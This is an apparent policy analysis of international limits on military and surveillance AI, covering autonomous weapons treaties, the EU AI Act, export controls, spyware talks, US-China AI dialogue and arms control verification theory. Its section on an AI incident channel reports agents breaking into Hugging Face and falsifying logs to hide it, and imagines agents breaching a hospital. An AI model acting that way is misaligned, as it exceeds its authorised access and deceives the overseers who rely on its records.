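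Willing states could avoid the consensus rule by negotiating through the General Assembly or on their own, as they did for landmines. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, but the General Assembly adopted the same text by vote a few days later.

### A treaty without the main military powers

The main argument against such a treaty is that it would not bind the countries that matter most. The United States, Russia and Israel vote against far weaker texts, and China and Türkiye, which also make advanced drones, abstained in 2025. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons had 74 parties by October 2025, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it, and it has not removed any warheads.

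A treaty could also put its members at a disadvantage. A country that borders Russia might give up a weapon that Russia keeps, which is presumably one reason Poland abstained in 2025. Members would also lose military strength without doing much to reduce military AI research worldwide, because most of it takes place elsewhere. India and South Korea add that two sets of rules would be worse than one, and the big powers might use the split as an excuse to stop talking.

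However, Russian and American opposition suggests that a treaty would have some effect on both countries even if they did not join. A CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it, so they could let the others adopt one and stay out. They may object because they expect a treaty to shape what counts as acceptable, or because American forces would find it harder to use these weapons alongside allies that have banned them.

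A treaty would also oblige its members to control their own companies, some of which supply parts and software to countries outside it. It might keep autonomous weapons from armed groups and criminal organisations, which the UN human rights office has warned could increasingly obtain weapons that target people. A government that has banned such weapons at home has more reason to stop their sale. Negotiators who don't need Russia's consent could restore what the experts removed, including the references to design and development. The ICRC adds that early action is easier, and gives the example of blinding lasers, which states banned before armies were using them widely.

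The case for going ahead is strongest for a ban limited to weapons that target people. Armies mostly want autonomy to hit vehicles, ships, aircraft and other drones, so members of such a ban would give up relatively little, and it would protect civilians where machines are most likely to make mistakes. Even Poland might be able to accept it. Under a ban on all autonomous weapons, countries near Russia would have to give up much more, and without the main powers it would do little to slow the research.

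## What limits on surveillance AI exist, and could more be agreed?

No treaty covers surveillance AI, and governments have no forum like the CCW in which to negotiate one. States accept arms control partly because each is safer if its rivals give up a weapon too. Police surveillance mostly affects people in the country that uses it, so neither Japan nor China would be safer if the other took down its street cameras. Intelligence agencies do spy across borders, but governments exempt them from nearly every rule on surveillance.

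Governments have made one worldwide promise on surveillance AI, a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating people on their behaviour). China and the other 192 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, adopted it in November 2021. It has no legal force, and three years later China's public security minister told police forces to move to predictive policing.

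### What the European Union bans

The EU's AI Act restricts surveillance AI more than any other binding law. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, originally banned eight practices (Modulos, *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, 2025). Six of them concern surveillance and the other two manipulation, but each surveillance ban leaves related uses legal.

| Banned | Still legal |
|---|---|
| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Three kinds of serious case; searches of recorded video |
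| Predicting crimes from a person's profile or personality alone | Predictions about places; help in assessing suspects whom facts already link to a crime |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV for a database | Databases of police photographs |
| Reading emotions at work or in schools | Reading emotions in police interviews or at borders |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexuality from a person's face or body | Some police sorting of lawfully collected data |
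| Social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment | Ordinary credit scores |

Police in the EU may scan faces live to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to locate a suspect in a listed crime with a maximum sentence of at least four years. To find one suspect, they have to scan everyone who walks past. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that police also need a national law that allows this, and permission from a judge or independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can ask for permission up to 24 hours later. Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

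In March 2025 Hungary's parliament banned Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify people who attended. Live scanning would break EU law, because attending was a minor offence, far below the four-year threshold. But the police could exploit the gap between live and recorded video by arguing that comparing photographs afterwards is not live scanning.

The AI Act does not apply to systems that governments use only for national security, because the EU's treaties leave national security to each member state. Denmark and Ireland are also largely exempt from the Act's bans on police uses of AI, because they have opt-outs from EU rules on policing.

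The 2026 amendments did little for people worried about surveillance. The new bans cover AI that makes child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many police tools, were due to start in August 2026, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed them to December 2027. That also delays a requirement for police to get authorisation when they use facial recognition to search recorded video for a suspect.

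Article 5 can redirect research only indirectly. The Act exempts research and development before a product goes on sale, and it does not stop a European company from selling a system abroad that it could not sell at home. Losing part of the European market should make the work less attractive, but a company with enough foreign customers can carry on.

### A human rights treaty with one ratification

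The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted a binding convention on AI in May 2024. It covers AI systems from design to decommissioning, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), and any country can join. But governments do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it excludes all national defence and most research on systems that nobody can use yet. The convention does say national security work must respect international human rights law, which already applied to it.

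By October 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Israel, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. It needs five ratifications to take effect, three of them from members of the Council of Europe, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so at least four more parties have to ratify, including three members.

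Governments can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them, while Ukraine said it would take "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act, so the convention may change little there. It could matter more in countries such as Georgia and Armenia, which have signed it but have no comparable law.

### Chinese rules for companies and for the police

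China has fairly strict rules on facial recognition, but they restrict companies much more than the police. Under the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, cameras that identify people in public places must be necessary for public security and have clear signs. Anyone who wants to use the images for another purpose needs each person's consent. The law also covers government bodies, but they need not tell people about the collection if that would impede their duties. Police investigating protesters could presumably always claim this exemption.

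Chinese regulations that took effect in June 2025 forbid businesses from making a face scan the only way to prove identity when another method would work. They also ban facial recognition in hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets, and require companies that store face data on 100,000 or more people to register with the authorities. The regulations do not apply to research or to training algorithms, so they do not directly redirect research. They might even push research towards police uses, because they make facial recognition harder to sell to hotels and shops without restricting sales to the police.

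### Blacklisting Chinese companies

The United States has tried to limit Chinese surveillance companies through export controls. In October 2019 it put eight of them on its Entity List for their part in the repression in Xinjiang, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii. American companies need a licence to sell technology to anyone on the list. In 2023 the US government made "protecting human rights worldwide" an explicit reason for adding a company, according to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. and International Partners Adopt New Code of Conduct for Export Controls* (2023).

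Hikvision's revenue kept growing, rising 60% from 57.7 billion yuan in 2019 to 92.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual reports, while profit stayed at about 12 billion. The flat profit may partly reflect the cost of replacing American parts, but China's property slump and tight local budgets also hurt the company.

SenseTime is a more relevant case for anyone who wants to redirect research, because it later moved into generative AI. In December 2021 the US government also banned Americans from investing in the company, which delayed its stock market listing by a few weeks. SenseTime's revenue from city surveillance systems roughly halved the next year. American pressure may have encouraged the move into generative AI, but Chinese cities had less money to spend during the pandemic, and after ChatGPT nearly every AI company wanted to work on language models.

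Blacklisting hurt NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the phone-hacking spyware Pegasus, more than it hurt Hikvision. Soon after the United States listed NSO in November 2021, the rating agency Moody's warned that the company might default on its debts. NSO depended on foreign governments that wanted good relations with Washington, while Hikvision could rely on sales to the Chinese police. Such sanctions therefore seem least effective against the companies that do the most work for a repressive government at home.

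### Export controls that leave out facial recognition

The main multilateral agreement on exports of surveillance technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which 42 states keep common lists of weapons and dual-use goods. Each state decides which sales to license. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) reports that since 2012 the lists have gained five categories of tools for secretly monitoring communications, including spyware. The five do not include facial recognition, which most states have refused to control because they fear disrupting legitimate trade. The European Commission dropped a proposal to control biometric tools after some industries and member states resisted. In July 2024 the United States proposed requiring licences for facial recognition "specially designed for mass-surveillance and crowd scanning", but it does not seem to have adopted the rule.

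The Wassenaar Arrangement also needs consensus to add anything to its control lists, and Russia, a member, has blocked several additions. China is not a member and could join only if all 42 member states agreed, as The Star's *Wassenaar Arrangement* (2026) reports. Other members have bypassed the Russian veto. In September 2025 the European Commission put items that Russia had blocked, such as quantum technology and chip-making equipment, on the EU's own list, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Governments could do the same for crowd-scanning software.

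The United States tried to build a group for this purpose, the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative. In March 2023, the United States and 23 other governments endorsed a voluntary code, promising to consider human rights when they license dual-use exports, according to the Bureau of Industry & Security's *Biden Administration and International Partners Release Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative* (2023). SIPRI (2024) hoped that a summit in Seoul in March 2024 would advance this work. The initiative has shown little public activity since Trump returned to office, so it is probably dormant. Bromley and Maletta suggest that the EU could take over if American leadership fades.

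Such a group would have real power over spyware. Bromley and Maletta found 188 companies that make spyware and similar tools, just over half of them in Europe. Of these companies, 68% are based in the 43 states that have promised in some form to use export controls against abuses. For facial recognition, the same governments would control a smaller share of the market, because China is the largest exporter.

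### Could the spyware talks be a model?

Governments have come closest to agreeing on limits for spyware, because it can harm them too. Foreign officials are much more exposed to spyware such as Pegasus than to surveillance cameras in Chinese cities. Freedom House's *How Pall Mall Process Can Help Combat Commercial Spyware Abuse* notes that spies have used spyware against members of the European Parliament and American diplomats.

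Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to deal with the commercial trade in hacking tools. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) recommends that governments consider the risk of repression before they license exports, and that they explore ways to exclude irresponsible companies from public contracts. On 11 November 2026 a smaller group endorsed guidelines under which companies should vet customers and stop sales when serious misuse is a credible risk. Only 14 of the 43 countries at the conference signed, according to Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*. The United States signed. Dnews' *Η Ελλάδα δεν συνυπέγραψε τους διεθνείς κανόνες για το spyware* reports that Greece, which had its own spyware scandal, did not.

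There is little evidence yet that the Pall Mall Process's 2025 code or its company guidelines work. A Ukrainian study found little sign that countries behind the code had changed how they handle offensive cyber tools, according to the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* (2026). Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that neither text sets penalties and that campaigners failed to get mandatory kill switches into the company guidelines. In July, Israel and India, where important sellers are based, were still not taking part.

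Some critics think the Pall Mall Process does harm. In *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026), Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a law professor and former UN expert on human rights and counterterrorism, says it moves governments from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. She has a point, since the code accepts that governments will buy these tools. But around 100 countries have already bought them, according to British intelligence, and a code requiring them all to stop would probably have attracted even fewer signatures. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, defends working with a small group on a narrow problem, saying bigger cyber initiatives have achieved little.

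The same approach could work for facial recognition if governments saw a danger to themselves. Many already see one in Chinese cameras. The US has barred federal agencies from buying Hikvision or Dahua equipment since 2019, and in 2022 Britain told departments to stop installing Chinese cameras at sensitive sites. But these restrictions were a response to fears of spying by Beijing, and cameras from trusted suppliers can invade people's privacy just as well.

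### Making trade conditional on safeguards

Johnson and colleagues want democracies to admit only products that meet common standards on surveillance, including disclosure of any AI that tracks or punishes workers and a right to contest its decisions. Johnson and colleagues reject the 1990s hope that trade would make China more democratic, and argue that buying goods made by closely watched workers rewards governments for repression.

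US import law offers a precedent for part of this. Since 2022 the United States has presumed that goods from Xinjiang involve forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The law has kept out many shipments, but producers can sell the same goods elsewhere or send them through other countries. Checking for surveillance would be even harder, because a factory can switch off its monitoring software when an inspector visits. Several auditing companies stopped working in Xinjiang in 2020 because they could not do credible inspections there.

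The trade conditions would also apply to the wrong people if the main worry is political policing, because a Chinese factory could give its workers every safeguard while the police outside went on scanning their faces. The democracies could demand changes to policing too, but the Chinese government would probably rather lose some exports than give up a tool it uses to stay in power. It could also retaliate, as it has done over chips by restricting critical minerals.

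Democracies would have trouble meeting the standard. The article's own example of intrusive monitoring is Amazon, which has delivery drivers use an app that scores their driving. It also cites an estimate by the consultancy Gartner that 60% of large employers were tracking workers digitally. Immigration agents in the United States scan people's faces without their consent. In August 2025 the US government revived a contract with the spyware company Paragon that it had suspended for review in 2024. China could reasonably ask why its exporters should follow rules that the United States has not adopted.

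Another difficulty is that if democracies stopped exporting facial recognition to repressive governments, those governments could buy more of it from China. They would find it harder to replace phone-hacking tools that few companies can make.

China usually answers that how a state polices its own people is its own business. This is a weak legal argument. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which China signed in 1998 but has never ratified, forbids arbitrary interference with privacy. The argument is much stronger politically because many governments want the same freedom, and EU members use a version of the argument to keep national security out of the AI Act. But sovereignty also gives every country the right to choose what it buys and what its companies may sell.

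### Which limits are within reach

Purchasing rules look the most attainable, because a government can adopt them on its own. *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side*, from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, makes this case for spyware. For facial recognition, a police force could require suppliers to delete the faces of people not on a watchlist and to refrain from training other products on police video. The second condition would affect research directly, since Beraja and colleagues found that police data helps companies develop new software. If the EU, Britain and Japan adopted the same conditions, suppliers would have a reason to design products that meet them. American immigration agencies would probably not join under this administration.

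Governments would give up little by being more transparent, although transparency would restrain them less than other measures would. Bromley and Maletta want common minimum standards for publishing data on export licences. Police could also publish their contracts, error rates and watchlist criteria. According to Starks, the Pall Mall countries have no system for reporting what they have done under their codes, so they could start by creating one.

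More countries would need to adopt export conditions. The American proposal of 2024 offers a usable definition, which the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and the United States could apply. Their agreement would matter even without China, since China and the United States together accounted for only 28% of the surveillance AI deals that Beraja and colleagues counted. It would stop companies in democracies from helping to build some repressive systems, but China would gain part of the business.

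Bans on particular uses will probably spread from one democracy to another, starting with uses that police would hardly miss. Emotion recognition is a good candidate for a ban because it is unreliable, and the EU still allows police to use it. It would be harder to win support for a ban on live facial recognition in Britain, where the government is buying more vans equipped with it.

A worldwide limit on police surveillance would need China's agreement, and nothing on offer gives Beijing a reason to accept one. China could more easily agree to rules for businesses, such as a right to refuse a face scan at a hotel or bank, because Chinese law already contains something similar.

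## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also promised to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for AI incidents. In November 2026 an American official described a further understanding about military decisions, but neither government has published it. The two countries have not agreed to limit the AI that either may research or build, and none of their agreements mentions surveillance.

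### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which focused on security risks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. China seemed to treat the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest.

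On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and the Chinese account included the same commitment. This is still the most specific agreement the two countries have made about AI. It was fairly easy to accept, since neither country was known to want a system that could launch nuclear weapons on its own.

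The statement covers only the last step, so an AI system that misreads radar data and reports incoming missiles could still lead a president to launch. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command unrealistic, and wants the two governments to look for red lines that both can accept. It is unclear whether Trump feels bound by Biden's statement. When Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, they declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised talks on nuclear risks. Their declaration does not mention AI (Xinhua's *Full text* (2026)).

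### The promises of May and September 2026

The Geneva talks had no follow-up for two years. Then Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and a few days later the Chinese foreign ministry announced that the presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House gave the agreement less prominence. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* lists Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry among the visit's results, but not AI.

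US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a "protocol" on television, particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Both governments fear criminals and terrorists getting such models, so this is an easier subject than what their own armies and police do with AI.

Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September produced the first matching texts on AI from the two sides. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) appears to reprint, announced that the countries had "established" a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026". In Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the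 next exchange "in November 2026". In both texts, the dialogue is meant for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the two sides promise "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the talks are not limited to systems far beyond human ability. The White House claimed that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the Chinese foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording". Chinese texts still refer to AI. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason to be cautious when only one government reports an agreement.

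### The unwritten understanding on military decisions

Only the American side has reported the understanding on military AI. AsiaOne reported that, the day after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Global Times gives the Chinese account of the meeting, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports what Trump told NBC. The table compares these accounts with the declaration the two presidents agreed to with Putin that day.

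| Account | AI in general | Military decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Bessent | US labs need to keep their lead | Humans always involved; no autonomous "major military actions" |
| Chinese account | Xi wants more coordination on safety risks, and AI always under human control | Not mentioned |
| Trump to NBC | Both leaders think guardrails are good | Not mentioned |
| Declaration with Russia | Not mentioned | Nuclear risks only |

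VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding. Xi's call for human control is compatible with Bessent's account, but it is about AI as a whole, and the Chinese text presents it as Xi's own view. The leaders probably discussed the subject, since Bessent was quite specific about it, but what Xi accepted is much less certain.

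Bessent's descriptions differ too. The first covers "any military decisions", but later in the interview he said "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Under the second, a general could order an attack and then let drones choose their own targets. Neither country would have to change much, because Pentagon policy already requires human judgment over the use of force, and the ban China has proposed covers only weapons that nobody can stop. In the same week, American diplomats in Geneva opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons.

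Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the governments need to define which decisions must stay with humans. Otherwise commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

### Has the dialogue started?

Bessent is the most visible official on the American side. In May, Fudan University in Shanghai cited a Wall Street Journal report that he would lead the dialogue, and he worked on the incident channel with Chinese officials just before the September summit, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China does not seem to have publicly named a lead of its own.

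Bessent also handles trade with China, so disputes over tariffs and chips could easily affect the AI talks. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, suggested in May that the two governments discuss chip exports at separate meetings to improve the atmosphere.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has formally met. On 10 November Bessent still described the incident channel as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release. Trump and Xi discussed AI on 19 November, and the governments could count that as the exchange they had promised for November. But by 5 December neither government seemed to have announced a session between officials or a working channel.

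The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year. In September, the two countries' armed forces promised to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", and a working group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The memorandum was still unfinished in November, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

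That is a discouraging precedent because the two armed forces already have regular meetings and written rules for encounters at sea and in the air, while the AI channel has to start without either.

### How an incident channel would work

The main purpose of a channel is to keep one country from mistaking an accident for an attack. Such accidents already happen. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

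Suppose an American company is testing agents and accidentally leaves them connected to the internet, and they break into the computers of a Chinese hospital. Neither government has published a procedure, but from what experts told VOA, a warning could work like this:

1. The company discovers the intrusion, stops the agents and reports it to the US government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says both countries would first need rules that force large AI companies to make such reports.
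2. American technical staff check whether the incident is serious enough to meet a threshold that the two governments have agreed in advance.
3. If it is, a designated American official contacts a designated Chinese one, explains when and how the agents got in, and says that nobody ordered an attack.
4. The Chinese official confirms receiving the warning and checks the details against the hospital's own records. The two stay in contact until both are satisfied that the intrusion is over.

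Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that if the agents had reached a system for commanding nuclear weapons, the warning should go quickly to both presidents.

The two governments would find it hard to agree on a threshold for warnings. Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an agent could be enough to trigger one, while Kyle Chan, also at Brookings, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. If the agents only copied patient records, Triolo's rule would require a warning and Chan's probably would not. A low threshold could overwhelm officials with minor reports, but with a high one, China might discover an intrusion it hadn't been warned about and suspect it was deliberate.

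A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it was unclear how either government would convince the other that an intrusion was not deliberate. The best evidence would be details the other side can check, such as times and internet addresses that match the hospital's logs. But those details could reveal how the company's agents work or where the hospital's network is weak. Triolo thinks the channel will last only if the two sides protect such information. And if the agents had falsified their logs, as happened at Hugging Face, the company might not know what had happened either.

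A hotline also works only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister refused a call from the US defense secretary. Technical staff might find it easier than ministers to keep talking in a crisis, because answering a question about server logs is less of a political statement.

A channel would be much less useful for deliberate attacks, since a government that launches an attack has little reason to report it. But it could help with attacks by criminals if both governments wanted to prove they were not responsible.

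### What Trump and Xi gain from their positions

Trump has refused to slow AI down. In Shenzhen, he rejected global regulation and called the technology "almost completely good", although he also said "we have to be careful", according to VOA. This position leaves American companies free to extend their lead. Talks and an incident channel suit him because they place little burden on those companies and give him something to announce after a summit. Chan thinks Trump's confidence that America is ahead makes it easier for him to approve the talks.

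Xi sounds more cautious. According to Financial Express' *US-China talks*, he said at the White House in September that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, and compared their competition to a race in which each tries to catch up with the other. But he did not offer to slow Chinese AI down or name any system that China would have to give up. Calling for human control makes China look responsible to other governments, especially next to an American president who rejects global rules. It also suits the Communist Party, which wants to control AI at home.

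China is behind, so it might gain from an American slowdown, though perhaps not much, since its companies learn from American models. It already gains some status from the talks. Bessent calls the two countries the "AI superpowers", which puts China on a level no other US rival has reached. Asia Times (2026) reports that many Chinese commentators were still suspicious in July, thinking that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the race and would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Washington did tighten them in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

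The two positions are closer than they sound. Both presidents want to keep developing AI quickly and to avoid an unintended disaster.

### Near the limit, or a base for more?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives it a reason to avoid limits. Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". According to Semafor, other American sceptics fear that even a dialogue could backfire, and the disagreement does not follow party lines. One danger is that officials who compare methods for testing models may also reveal their own models' weaknesses.

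Some supporters of the talks want to keep them narrow for now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends treating a short list of risks as technical problems and postponing red lines and limits on model releases until the two sides have built some trust. It also recommends keeping export controls out of the talks.

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, more ambitious cooperation would probably take at least one or two years to develop. Diplomats and security officials would supervise while technical bodies compared their methods for evaluating models. The two governments could begin with the risks of cyberattacks and biological weapons, then perhaps move on to AI that escapes human control. Both would need institutions with enough expertise to define the risks and enough authority to carry out what they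 agree to.

Chinese scholars are often among the optimists. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. Xiao is deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, which also wants scholars and retired officers to keep meeting when official talks stall. Wu Xinbo, an international relations specialist at Fudan University, told Global Times that working teams should now put the presidents' understandings into practice. As scholars at Chinese universities, both are unlikely to criticise Xi's diplomacy in public, but their proposals require little trust between the two governments.

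McGuire is probably right about binding limits, at least for the next few years. But an incident channel can help both countries even if they keep racing. It should soon be clear whether they are serious about it, since naming contacts and defining an incident would take only months.

Even the ambitious proposals would do little to redirect research, because they start with dangers that both governments fear, such as a terrorist with a biological weapon or an AI agent that nobody can control. Both governments want police surveillance and most military AI, and nobody in these talks has asked either of them to cut back.

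## Why is AI harder to limit by treaty than earlier technologies?

Two governments that both want to limit AI can still fail to agree, because each needs to check that the other is complying, and those checks can reveal secrets. This problem is much older than AI, but it is worse for AI because civilian and military software look alike, and because armies and companies use AI for so many purposes a treaty would not limit.

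### Why arms control is rare

Rival countries seldom agree to limit arms, even though doing so would save them the expense of an arms race. Fear of cheating doesn't fully explain this, because a country could ease that fear by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that countries refuse because inspectors looking for banned weapons would also see other things that a rival could use in a war, such as how a base is defended.

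In their model, country B could arm secretly and country A monitors it. (The results are similar when both can arm.) Monitoring must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B would not risk it. It must also reveal so little else that A would not do better by using what it has learned to attack B or build up its own forces. The two countries cannot make a deal if A needs more monitoring than B can tolerate.

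Leaving out the discount on future payoffs, B complies if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λG − k

Here τ is the chance that A detects an attempt by B to arm, λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds before A can react, and k is the cost of the attempt. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapon than if A caught and punished B. S is the most that A can offer B for complying. B loses S if the attempt succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if the attempt fails and A detects it.

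Suppose an attempt costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, G is 65 and S is 10. B's expected gain from cheating is 0.1 × 65 − 1 = 5.5. If A has a 50% chance of detecting the attempt, B's expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) × 10, also 5.5. The minimum chance of detection is therefore 50%. Suppose also B can tolerate monitoring that gives A up to an 80% chance of detection at a site with few other secrets, but only 40% at a site with many.

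| Chance that A detects cheating | Enough for A? | Safe for B at a site with few other secrets? | Safe for B at a site with many? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | No | Yes | Yes |
| 50% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 75% | Yes | Yes | No |
| 100% | Yes | No | No |

At the site with few secrets, monitoring of 50% or 75% satisfies both countries. At the other site, no level does.

Verifying a treaty takes more inspection when the weapons are small, quick to build or hard to tell from civilian goods. Governments will accept less inspection if the weapons share a site with other secrets, especially those that keep them in power. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein did this to protect himself. The inspectors wanted access to his palaces and to the office that had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal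 security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, so neutral inspectors did not reassure him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons and invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship takes years to build and spies can easily see it. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers. Britain also feared that inspectors would discover how low its military stocks were.

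The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how a deal can become possible. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later designed a sensor that could detect a banned missile leaving a factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders decided that their generals had exaggerated the danger of inspections.

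The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries, and documents from the time support much of the argument. But the theory assumes that governments would want a deal if they could verify compliance. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that this willingness has to come first.

### Nuclear plants, chemicals, satellites and AI

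Nearly all military technology is related to some civilian technology, but some kinds are much easier to limit than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains this with two scales. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, which depends on how the technology looks, how people make and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use it. Low distinguishability increases the monitoring needed to verify a treaty, and high integration reduces the monitoring that states will accept.

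| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites until 1970 | High | Low | No nuclear weapons in orbit; no inspections |
| Nuclear | Low | Low | Non-Proliferation Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Chemical | Low | Low in armies, high in industry | Ban with inspections that protect trade secrets |
| Satellites since 1970 | Low | High | No limits on anti-satellite weapons |
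| AI | Low | High and rising | No limits |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so nuclear inspectors have to go inside. Governments can tolerate this because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial know-how, but not that they would learn wider military secrets. They also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow.

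Some of the chemicals that factories make for ordinary products are also ingredients in weapons. Armies kept chemical weapons in specialised units, so inspecting those units revealed little about the rest of their forces. But the chemical industry supplies much of the economy, and companies pressed for limits on what inspectors could see.

Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence was confident it would notice a bomb in orbit. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to prove it was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create an unacceptable risk of exposing secrets. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed.

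Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to have the same problems as the later satellites. A program that finds tumours in medical scans and one that finds tanks in drone video can have a similar design and run on the same chips, so an inspector would have to examine the software itself. That could expose a company's most valuable product or show how an army's other systems work.

The record mostly supports them. Of the five technologies they put in this worst category, only biological weapons are subject to a treaty, and that treaty has no inspections. However, another of the five is the motor vehicle, which few governments would have wanted to ban. The ratings are also the researchers' own judgements.

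Military and civilian versions of a technology can also become easier or harder to tell apart over time. Long-range missiles became easier to tell from space rockets when armies moved them into silos, while civilian drones became harder to distinguish from military ones after about 2006 as cheap civilian models spread. AI might become easier to limit if developers built military systems on visibly different hardware, though they have little reason to do so now.

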